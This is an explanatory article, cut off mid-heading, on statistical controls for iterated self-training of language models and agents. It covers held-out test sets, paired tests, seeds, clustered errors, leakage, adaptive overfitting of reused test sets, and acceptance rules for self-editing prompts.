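# Experimental controls for iterated self-training: problem order, held-out test sets, seeds and iteration-zero baselines

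## How an iterated self-training experiment works and how it can mislead

Iterated self-training is a way of improving an AI system with material that the system itself produces. The system attempts some problems, a filter keeps part of its output, and the kept part is used to update the system, which then attempts more problems. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines such loops by two properties: they run without people labelling or correcting the data along the way, and each pass builds on the results of earlier passes. The loop may still include an answer key, an automatic checker or a stronger teacher model.

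Experimenters usually plot the system's score after each pass. A rising curve is the standard evidence that the system is learning, but several other things can produce the same curve.

The loops are of two kinds. In one, each pass changes the system's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. In the other, the weights stay fixed and the system accumulates notes that it reads before later tasks.

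### Loops that change the weights

The best-known loop that changes a model's weights is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It starts with GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and a set of questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question, and a program discards the reasoning that led to wrong answers. For each question the model missed, the program gives it the correct answer as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to that answer. If it succeeds, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint. The program then fine-tunes the model (trains its weights further) on everything it kept, and the new model begins the next round. Fine-tuning restarts from the original weights each time, so only data passes from one round to the next. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test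 of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent when prompted with worked examples and 72.5 percent after STaR.

Majority-vote self-training needs no answer key. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 540 billion weights answer each question 32 times, took the most common answer as correct, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached it. In one example, a restaurant bill has a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20 percent tip. Two sampled solutions arrive at $108 and a third omits the appetizer and gets $96, so the first two become training data. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. An answer that matches the majority gets a reward of 1, any other answer gets 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They trained on the test questions themselves, without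 the answers. This raised one seven-billion-weight model's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition.

A majority vote measures agreement, and the majority can be wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) shows that when such training runs for long enough, the reward jumps while accuracy on separate test problems collapses, because the model has learned to give consistent answers whether or not they are right. The reward used in training therefore cannot replace a separate test of accuracy.

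### Loops that change a written memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for agents, which are language models that act in an environment such as a web browser. In the version without training examples, the agent takes tasks one at a time, and a second language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. If it judges the attempt successful, the method extracts a reusable routine, replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name, and adds the routine to the memory that the agent reads from then on. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, the agent succeeded on 35.5 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for the best earlier system without human-written site knowledge.

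*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general lessons and also learns from failures. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice. Before a task, the agent retrieves the items from the most similar past tasks. Afterwards, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure, writes new items from it and adds them to the store. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, success on 684 WebArena tasks rose from 40.5 percent without memory to 48.8 percent with it.

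Both memory methods compute their score on the same stream of tasks the agent is learning from, with no separate test at the end.

### A small example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher has a small language model and 700 school word problems with known answers. She splits the problems at random into a training stream of 500, a *development set* of 100 and 100 *held-out problems*. In each *round*, or iteration, the model attempts the next 100 problems in the stream, a program keeps the correct solutions, and fine-tuning on those solutions produces the next version of the model. The stream lasts five rounds.

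*Iteration zero* is the model before any update. The experimenter scores it and every later version with the same prompt, answer-length limit, grader and number of sampled answers per problem. A problem's *solve rate* is the share of its sampled answers that are correct, and a version's score is its average solve rate across problems.

The held-out problems are never used for training, stored in a memory or used to choose between versions. Scores on the development set may guide choices during the experiment, such as when to stop or whether to replace the current version with a new one (the *acceptance rule* decides the latter). A set used to make these choices can't also be the final test.

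An *arm*, or condition, is one version of the experiment. Her three arms are self-training, training on a stronger model's solutions, and the *frozen control*, an untrained copy that goes through the same evaluations. A *run* is one complete execution of an arm, from iteration zero to round five. Schröder (2026) calls this a lineage in *The Frontier Must Grow*. She makes three runs of each arm, which differ only in their *seeds*, the numbers that fix a computer's random choices. The training seed controls random choices in training, the order seed controls the sequence of stream problems, and the evaluation seed controls the sampling of answers at test time.

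The same vocabulary applies loosely to memory agents. Each task is a round, and iteration zero is the agent with an empty memory. A run is one pass through the whole stream of tasks, as in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026). For comparison, the experimenter gives the same agent the same stream with its memory switched off.

### What a score contains

The number she plots after each round mixes the ability that the method produced with four other things.

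The first is the difficulty of the problems. If each round has its own test problems, an easy batch looks like progress. Order can also matter. Ye and colleagues found that the usual sequence of WebArena tasks runs roughly from easy to hard.

Sampling luck comes next. A language model that answers one problem several times may be right on some attempts and wrong on others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, the variation that comes from having drawn these questions and not others, and shows that the two variances add up to the total. For one answer to each of *n* independently drawn problems, with *pᵢ* the solve rate on problem *i* and *p* the average solve rate over all problems that might have come up, the identity is

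total variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*n* + variance of *pᵢ*/*n*.

The first term on the right is prediction noise and the second is data noise. With 100 problems and an average score of 50 percent, the total standard error is 5 points. If the model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem, all of that error is prediction noise. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, all of it is data noise, and rerunning the model on the same problems will give exactly the same score.

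Scores also vary because of luck in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated trainings that differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of a small block of added weights and the order of the training data. The models answered without random sampling, so any spread in their scores came from training. The variance from training was roughly twice the variance from sampling. *Signal and Noise* (2025) divides training luck into noise from the seed, noise from the order of the data, and noise between neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A lucky model does answer more problems correctly, and a retest will confirm it, but another run of the same method may not repeat the gain, so it is a mistake to credit the method.

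The last component is selection, by the experimenter or by the loop itself. Selection adds no new random variation, but it favours results that chance has already raised. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until performance levelled off and wrote, "we report the best results". Their CommonsenseQA figure comes from the benchmark's 1,221 development questions because the test set was withheld. This hardly affects their main finding, a gain of 36 points, since the standard error on 1,221 questions is about 1.3 points. Selection matters more for their comparison with a model thirty times larger, which scored 73.0.

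Suppose that a careless colleague repeats the word-problem experiment and that the training doesn't improve the model. He tests each round on a different batch of 100 problems, with one answer per problem. In every round he trains two candidates, keeps the one that scores higher on that batch, and reports that same score. The table's selection column shows the extra points he gains by keeping the higher-scoring candidate.

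| Round | Ability due to the method | Problems drawn | Sampling luck | Training luck | Selection | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 50 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 48 |
| 2 | 50 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +3 | 51 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 53 |
| 4 | 50 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | +3 | +1 | +2 | +3 | 59 |

No single accident exceeds 3 points, yet the score rises in every round and ends 14 points higher. An ordinary significance test comparing 45 and 59 correct answers out of 100 gives a p-value just under 0.05, so the colleague could call his result statistically significant.

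The iteration-zero score can also mislead. A limit on answer length lowers that score alone if it cuts off the untrained model but not the later models, which write shorter answers. Choosing test problems that the untrained model has already failed can have a similar effect. Schröder's first test set consisted of 889 short programs whose output the untrained model had failed to predict in four attempts each. On a retest it got 12 right, and after one round of training the four runs got between 92 and 131. On a new test set, chosen without regard to the untrained model's failures, the first round raised the average only from 8.3 to 8.7 percent. Later rounds brought gains on that set, so the low starting score explains only part of the improvement on the first set.

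### Why repetition makes matters worse

A single before-and-after test is open to all of these errors. Repeating the loop adds two difficulties.

Chance effects in one round can carry over to the next, because the model trained in round one generates the training data for round two. Restarting from the original weights doesn't prevent this. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, fine-tuned the base model afresh in each round, as STaR does, but the previous round's model had generated the examples. In the simplest case, where every round adds an independent chance effect with a standard deviation of 3 points and later rounds keep it, the standard deviation between runs after *t* rounds is 3√*t* points, which is 3 points after one round and 6.7 after five. Successive scores within a run also share these effects, so a smooth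 climb can look more convincing than it is.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Three runs of reinforcement learning on a majority vote used the same 256 problems in the same order in each round and differed only in the training seed. In round one their training signals were nearly identical, with the majority right on 77.0, 77.5 and 77.9 percent of the problems where one formed. All three runs started near 18 percent on 60 AIME problems, but after the first update they scored 20.8, 0.0 and 29.5 percent. An experimenter who had made only the third run and stopped after one round would have reported a gain of 11 points. Yet every run eventually broke down into endless repetition, one after a single update and the others after two and three. Xu and colleagues limit the finding to this configuration.

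When an agent keeps written memories, accidents can carry over into later tasks in a form that people can read. Ye and colleagues observed an agent answering questions about distances on a map website that sometimes failed to load. The agent fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, and occasionally got the right answer. The trick then went into memory. Whether it appeared at all depended on chance, but the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks.

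The other difficulty is that a curve has more points to choose from. In the example, a score has a standard error of 5 points. If nothing changes and the scores are independent, a single later score will equal the true value on average, but the best of five will exceed it by an average of 5.8 points. A loop can make such choices automatically in every round. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) follows eight runs of an agent-improvement loop whose individual selection steps were no better than chance. The scores used for selection rose, but independent re-evaluation found no real improvement, and the runs drifted further apart with each round.

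Each false explanation has a control that removes it, or at least makes its size visible:

| What can raise the curve | Control |
|---|---|
| Lucky answers at test time | Many samples per problem, compared with a frozen control |
| Easier problems in later rounds | The same held-out problems in every round |
| A problem order that suits the system | Several order seeds |
| A lucky training run | Several runs per arm with different training seeds |
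| A starting score measured too low | Iteration zero under the same settings as later rounds, on problems not chosen for its failures |
| Choosing the best round or version by its test score | Choices made on the development set, or a final round fixed in advance |
| Reusing a test set until the choices fit it | Fresh held-out problems for the final comparison |
| Practice on the test problems | A check for overlap between held-out problems and training data or memory |

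## Statistical theory: why every condition is scored on the same held-out problems

Scoring every version of a system on the same held-out problems prevents an easy batch from being mistaken for progress, and it also makes each comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the statistics for language models, treating the test problems as a random sample from a much larger population of possible problems. Later papers have measured how much precision the method gains in practice and replaced some of its approximations that fail on small tests.

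### The error in a difference

Suppose the researcher with the word problems has 200 held-out problems and samples one answer to each from the model. It scores 50 percent at iteration zero and 55 percent after round five.

If she drew a separate set of 200 problems for each version, the errors in the two scores are independent and their variances add up:

variance of the difference = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₅(1 − *p*₅)/*n*

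With *p*₀ = 0.50, *p*₅ = 0.55 and *n* = 200, this comes to about 0.0025. Its square root gives a standard error of about 5 points, which is as large as the rise itself. If the model had not changed, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would still appear about a third of the time.

Now suppose both versions answered the same 200 problems. For each problem she subtracts the earlier result from the later one. The difference *dᵢ* is +1 for a win (wrong before, right now), −1 for a loss and 0 if nothing changed. With *W* wins and *L* losses, the gain is (*W* − *L*)/*n*, and

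variance of the difference = [(*W* + *L*)/*n* − ((*W* − *L*)/*n*)²]/*n*

Twenty wins and ten losses give the same 5-point gain, but the variance is now (0.15 − 0.0025)/200, so the standard error is 2.7 points.

Scoring both versions on the same problems reduces the variance of the difference between their scores because problem difficulty affects both. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the solve rates of the two versions on problem *i*. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance by 2Cov(*a*, *b*)/*n*, where the covariance measures how much the two solve rates rise and fall together across problems. In the simplest case, training adds the same amount *g* to every solve rate, so *bᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *g*. Subtracting *aᵢ* from *bᵢ* leaves *g* however hard the problem is, and the only remaining noise comes from sampling the answers. With separate sets, a hard problem in one set has no counterpart in the other,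 so the effect of difficulty doesn't cancel.

In the example, both versions solve 90 problems and neither solves 80. Those 170 problems help show how hard the test is, but not which version is better. If the two versions' successes had been unrelated, about 100 problems would have had different outcomes instead of 30, and the paired standard error would have been 5 points, no better than with separate sets. So pairing helps only to the extent that the versions agree, and successive versions of one model usually agree a lot.

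### Counting wins and losses

The 30 discordant problems also allow an exact test that needs no standard error. If training made no difference overall, each discordant problem is equally likely to be a win or a loss, and the chance of 20 or more wins in 30 is 0.049. This is the one-sided sign test, which is the exact form of McNemar's test when applied to two systems on the same problems. A two-sided test, which also counts results equally extreme in the other direction, gives 0.099.

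McNemar's original version approximates the same calculation. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tested five models on the same 164 programming problems under 27 prompts, gives the formula as (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant problems. Here that is 100/30 = 3.33, for a two-sided p-value of 0.068. The exact test is just as easy to run and gives a larger p-value in this case.

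The one-sided p-value, 0.049, is legitimate if the experimenter chose the direction before seeing any scores. Otherwise the two-sided value, 0.099, is the right one. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the one-sided test because it tests only whether an optimized version of a model has become worse. The case for a one-sided test is weaker in self-training, since these loops can also damage a model, as the collapsed runs in *Phantom Gains* show. Even when the test is legitimate, the result is fragile. If one win had been a loss, giving 19 wins and 11 losses, the one-sided p-value would have doubled to 0.10.

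A large effect can be detected with far fewer problems. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, 8 wins and 1 loss. The gain is 35 percentage points, and the nine discordant problems alone give a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

### Test sets that break the comparison

If an experimenter draws a new random sample of problems each round, the first calculation applies, and the error is 5 points instead of 2.7. Random sampling introduces no systematic error, but taking the next 200 problems from a stream does if the problems get easier as the stream goes on.

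A researcher may still want new problems, because old ones can leak into the training data. If she keeps a copy of the original system (iteration zero), she can score both it and the current version on each new set, which keeps the comparison paired. The original system's scores on successive sets also show how much their difficulty varies.

Different arms can also end up with different problems. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, compared two ways of training models to repair code. They made test problems by randomly replacing symbols in working programs and keeping the programs that then failed, so each model had its own set of broken programs. They then reran the conventionally trained model on the other model's set. It scored 13.9 percent, compared with 13.7 percent on its own set and 18.8 percent for the new method. Without this rerun, they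 could not have known that the mismatch had not produced the gap.

The same fault can be harder to notice when a script drops the problems on which a system crashed or ran out of time, so that each arm is scored only on the problems it finished. It is safer to count those problems as failures or to drop them from every arm. Choosing the problems based on one version's failures, as with Schröder's 889 programs, biases the comparison even though every version is then scored on the same set.

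Mismatched test problems are hardest to fix when a system writes its own test. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. In the runs that asked for improvement, the model drafted a new prompt, wrote test questions, tried them on a copy of itself running the draft, and decided whether to adopt it. The models held 1,764 of these test conversations. Stroganov searched them for repeated questions and found only 25 that a model had put to two versions of its prompt in the same round, and 44 that it used again in a later round, 37 of them from Grok-4. The search looked for identical wording, so the true numbers may be higher. With so few repeated questions, there are almost no answers to the same question to compare from one round to the next.

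Stroganov therefore re-evaluated a sample of the adopted changes blind. For each change, he had the model answer a question it had used at the time, once under the old prompt and once under the new. The same model, running the old prompt, then judged the two unlabeled answers in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same both times. In 76 comparisons across five models, the judge preferred the new prompt 18 times and the old one 16 times, and had no stable preference in the other 42. GPT-4o, which had one run of 101 rounds, showed no stable preference in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's changes won 3 times and lost 8. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 7 wins and 1 loss, though 5 of the wins were over having no prompt.

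This design restores the pairing, since both versions answer the same question. It doesn't make the questions representative, because the model still picked them for the occasion, and the model under study is also the judge. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit shows whether a model can tell its versions apart, not whether the later ones are better. Showing improvement would require someone other than the model to choose the questions before the first round.

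### Several answers per problem

Once the problems are the same, luck in sampling is often the largest source of error left, and more answers per problem reduce it. With *K* answers from each version, Miller's formula for the paired variance is

variance of the difference = (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K* + *σ*_B²/*K*)/*n*

Here *ω*² is the variance across problems of the true change in solve rate, and *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the average variances of a single answer from each version. More answers per problem shrink the last two terms, but only more problems shrink the *ω*² term. In Miller's illustration with 198 problems, going from one answer per problem to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

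Measurements suggest that the gain is often larger than that for closely related models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, testing both on 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error due to sampling. An unpaired analysis of the two training curves found no meaningful difference. On the same data, a paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The fluctuations in a single curve would not have revealed the noise from the choice of tasks, because every point on the curve uses the same tasks.

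Treating ten answers to each of 200 problems as 2,000 independent results makes the error bars too small. The experimenter should average the answers to each problem and then compare conditions problem by problem. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that acts in a simulated household and edits its own weights between tasks. The original and edited agents each attempted every held-out task 48 times with matching random seeds, and the paper uses the task as the unit of analysis. The completion rate rose from 41.6 to 45.2 percent, a gain of 3.6 points (95 percent interval 1.9 to 5.2).

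Running 48 attempts was worthwhile because individual outcomes often changed in both directions. Of the pairs that shared a task and a seed, 15.5 percent went from failure to success and 11.9 percent from success to failure. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the net gain was only 3.6 points. With a single attempt at each of 200 such tasks, the standard error would have been 3.7 points, too large to detect that gain.

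Miller advises against removing sampling luck by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always give its most likely answer. Doing so changes the system under test and can turn one kind of noise into another that averaging won't remove. For example, if the solve rates on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero turns each rate into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between problems.

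### Problems from one template

All the formulas so far assume independent problems, but many tests contain related ones, such as ten versions of a word problem with different names and numbers, or several questions about one passage. A model that learns how to solve the word problem may start getting all ten versions right at once, and those ten gains are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

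Clustered standard errors deal with this by adding up the deviations within each family before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √[sum over families of (sum within the family of (*dᵢ* − *d̄*))²]

where *d̄* is the average difference. If every family has one member, this reduces to the ordinary paired formula. Suppose instead that the 200 problems come from 20 templates with ten versions each, that the 20 wins are two whole templates, and that the 10 losses are a third. The gain is still 5 points, but the standard error goes from 2.7 to 8.6. The sign test has the same weakness. It counts 20 against 10 when the evidence is really two templates against one.

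The size of the correction varies widely across real tests. Miller reports that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages. It increased the standard error by a tenth on a third test, which has about three questions per passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing tests from a large pool of school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Most of the increase follows from a textbook formula, which multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) for *m* problems per template. The correlation *ρ* between problems from one template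 was 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8. The rest arises because the 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied unusually little. At that correlation, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

These figures are for one model's score. Comparing two versions cancels some of a template's difficulty, along with everything else the versions share, so clustering matters only in the score differences between the versions. The experimenter has to check for it in her own data.

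Clustered errors need a reasonable number of clusters, and Qiu adds most to Miller's advice on tests that have too few. On tests built from ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the right score only 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to the clustered formula, raised this to 85 percent. On a coding test whose tasks all came from a single software project, resampling projects failed every time, because one project can't show how projects differ. Qiu recommends estimating *ρ* from earlier results on other problems or other systems and widening the interval accordingly, which brought coverage to 93 percent or better for ordinary accuracy scores. An experimenter who has run many rounds of self-training already has such results.

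### The smallest gain a test can detect

Before starting, she can calculate how large a true gain must be for the test to detect it. The usual standard, an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, requires a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes a starting score of 50 percent and independent problems. In the one-answer column for shared problems, 15 percent of the problems are discordant, as in the worked example. The last column assumes that the choice of problems accounts for a fifth of the paired variance, which is roughly the upper end of what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

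| Held-out problems | Separate sets, one answer | Same set, one answer | Same set, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | more than 30 points | about 25 points | about 10 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 4.4 points | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |

Testing on 200 problems with one answer each therefore can't reliably detect the 5-point gain in the example. If the true gain were 5 points, she would get a significant two-sided result less than half the time. With ten answers per problem, she would usually detect it. Miller, using somewhat different assumptions, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 problems and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000.

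The last column's figure of 10 points for 30 problems, the length of two AIME papers, comes from the normal approximation, which is doubtful at this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that the approximation usually produces error bars that are far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred problems, and they recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones. Miller had considered it good enough for general use, given a large number of questions. An exact two-sided test can't reach the 5 percent level with fewer than six discordant problems, so even a model that loses none must gain six of the 30, or 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of doing that, its true gain must be about 25 points, and the 15 percent assumption no longer applies.

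In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold specifically for self-improving systems. It too grows with the square root of the share of discordant problems and shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, but it also rises each time the system uses the same test set to choose between versions.

### Unrepresentative and leaked problems

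Scoring two conditions on the same test set cancels whatever affects both scores equally, but it doesn't correct for a test set on which training helps more than it would elsewhere. If all 200 problems are about restaurant bills and the model has learned to handle restaurant bills, the error bar on the paired difference will be narrow but centred on a larger gain than training gives on word problems in general.

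Leaked problems do the same, and the resulting gain can look very convincing. Suppose 20 of the 200 held-out problems are also in the training stream. Iteration zero solves ten of them, and by round five the model has memorised all 20. If nothing else changes, the score rises by 5 points, with ten wins and no losses. The one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.001, far smaller than the 0.049 for the genuine gain of the same size.

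Leaks that predate the experiment usually harm this comparison less, because if the model saw the test problems in its original training, iteration zero benefits too and much of the advantage cancels out. The rest remains because the high starting score leaves less room for improvement, and self-training might bring out answers that the model only half remembers. Overlap between the test problems and the loop's own material raises only the later scores. Sun and colleagues' guarantee formally requires the test set to be independent of the development data and the starting system. *TTRL* gives up this separation by design, using majority votes to train on the test questions themselves, so its gains are improvements on the questions it trained on.

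The basic check is to search for the held-out problems in everything the system learns from, first for identical text and then for long shared runs of words. Masking names and numbers before the search catches problems that differ only in those. The search has to be repeated in every round because it must include the problems and solutions that the system writes itself. For a memory agent, the search covers the stored notes, which may contain an answer without the question. The experimenter can then recompute the gain without the suspect problems and report both figures.

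Text searches miss problems that share an origin but little wording, so the split itself has to keep those problems in the same group. Qiu's first analysis split templates into two groups within each difficulty level. But the levels contained easier and harder versions of the same 100 original questions, and in each of 20 splits, at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in the first group also appeared in the second. Splitting by original question removed the overlap. The main result did not change, but a secondary result, on whether any of 16 attempts succeeds, looked weaker.

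When some overlap between training and test material is unavoidable, the experimenter can compare the gains on familiar and unfamiliar material. About half of the held-out tasks in Fan and colleagues' experiment took place in rooms that also occurred in training. The edited agent gained 2.6 points in those rooms and 4.4 points in rooms it had never seen, so memorised rooms can't explain the gain. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so the difference is not evidence that the edit works better in new rooms.

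## Reusing one test set over many rounds: theory and trials of acceptance rules

Scoring every version on the same held-out problems gives the most precise comparison, as long as nobody acts on the scores. Once the experimenter or the training loop uses the scores to select versions, the surviving versions gradually become fitted to those particular problems. The score on the reused set then rises faster than ability on new problems, an effect known as *adaptive overfitting*.

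The conflict is strongest in loops with an acceptance rule. Agents that rewrite their own prompts or code usually test each proposed version on a small development set and keep it if the score goes up. STaR has no such rule, so each round's model replaces the last one regardless of its score.

### Three sources of false acceptance

Suppose the researcher with the word problems adds this rule to her loop, using her 100 development problems and one answer to each. Suppose also that none of the proposed changes has any real effect and that 15 percent of the problems are discordant, as before. The difference in score between two versions then has a standard error of 3.9 points, and a candidate that is no better still outscores the current version about 45 percent of the time.

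Trying several candidates per round makes this worse. If she tests eight and their chance errors are independent, the best of them will beat the current version by 5.5 points on average.

Testing over many rounds is a separate source of error. Even with one candidate per round and a proper test at the 5 percent level, 200 rounds will produce about ten false acceptances. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one that passes.

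The remaining source is a proposer that responds to earlier scores. For example, if the current version fails a development problem about train timetables, the proposer may add a line to the prompt that fixes only that problem. The new version then has an advantage on this set before the test begins.

Sun and colleagues point out that selecting among candidates and testing repeatedly would cause false acceptances even if every round had fresh problems. Correcting for the number of tests can deal with both. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, a permitted error of 0.05 becomes 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003, for each comparison. But this assumes that the candidates don't depend on the test problems, which isn't true if the proposer has been given the scores.

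### Why counting the tests is not enough

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) extended their earlier theory of this dependence to the reuse of held-out sets. To demonstrate the problem on pure noise, they generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random numbers (attributes) and a label chosen by coin flip. They split the points equally into a training set and a held-out set. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept those whose correlations exceeded a low threshold, and built a classifier in which 500 of them voted. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63 percent, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 percent on such data.

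The 13 points come from about 500 of the 10,000 attributes, which pass both checks by chance. Each predicts about 50.6 percent of the holdout labels, an advantage too small to notice, but all of them happen to favor the correct labels on this particular holdout, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The classifier's score would pass even a Bonferroni correction for the 10,000 checks and the final test, since that would require a score about 4.4 standard errors above chance and the classifier's is 26 standard errors above chance. A self-improving agent can go wrong in the same way, by accumulating many small changes that each happened to suit the development problems.

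Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the *reusable holdout*, limits what the analyst learns. In their main algorithm, Thresholdout, she can submit any measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares its values on the training set and the holdout. If the two are close, she learns only that they are close. Otherwise she gets the holdout value with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment on noise. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

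A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. After *k* answers there are at most 2^*k* such sequences, so the analyst can have reached at most 2^*k* different next questions. If each of those questions has a tiny chance of getting a misleading answer, the chance that any of them does is at most 2^*k* times as large. SparseValidate limits the number of sequences by stopping after a set number of answers that signal overfitting.

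Even with these remedies, a data set can support far fewer adaptive questions than questions fixed in advance. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions it can support grows exponentially with its size if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but only linearly if she chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. The reusable holdout raises the growth in the adaptive case to quadratic.

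### How far reuse has misled in practice

These results describe the worst case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied what had happened in a field that reused its test sets for years. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, then used them to test models from about a decade of research.

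Every model did worse on the new images, by roughly 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 14 on ImageNet. The pattern across models suggests a cause other than overfitting. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the latest models should have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed and the newer models kept their lead. AlexNet, an early neural network, trailed the best ImageNet model by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

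Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they included only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet test set.

This is more reassuring about comparisons between models than about small self-improvement loops. The original test sets had 10,000 and 50,000 images, and the models differed by tens of points. A loop that makes hundreds of decisions about gains of a few points, using 40 or 100 problems, can fit the noise far more easily.

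### Betting on each candidate

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes an acceptance rule for loops of this kind. PACE runs the candidate and the current version on the same development problems, ignores ties, and bets on each discordant problem that the candidate will win. Its wealth, *E*, starts at 1 and changes after each bet:

*E* becomes *E* × [1 + *λ*(2*w* − 1)]

where *w* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *λ* is the fraction of the wealth at stake. With *λ* = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for an error level of 5 percent, and rejects it if the problems run out first.

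If the candidate is no better than the current version, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the bets make no money on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The loop can therefore check after every problem and stop early, which would invalidate an ordinary sign test. But a candidate with no losses needs eight wins to reach 20 (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), while a one-sided sign test with a fixed number of problems needs five.

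ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, that solved school mathematics problems under an editable system prompt. In each round, another model suggested one edit to the prompt. The rule used 40 development problems to accept or reject the edit, and 120 separate audit problems measured the effect of each accepted edit. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise.

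In one trial there was no large improvement to find, and the models sampled their answers at random, as deployed models usually do. The rule "keep it if the score rose" accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, depending on the model, and 72 to 100 percent of them were false according to the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest lost nothing even though all its accepted edits were false, so false acceptances can be harmless. PACE accepted less than one edit per run on average, as did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems. These averages come from only three seeds. The trial is therefore good evidence for using some statistical test, but weak evidence on whether betting is the best one.

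In a second trial, with five seeds, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it was the one real improvement available. PACE and the ordinary paired test both accepted that edit and no others. The simple rule usually accepted it too, but 30 to 42 percent of its acceptances were false. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the simple rule gained an average of 54 points (standard deviation 30 across seeds), and PACE gained 74 (standard deviation 4).

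### Counting every possible history

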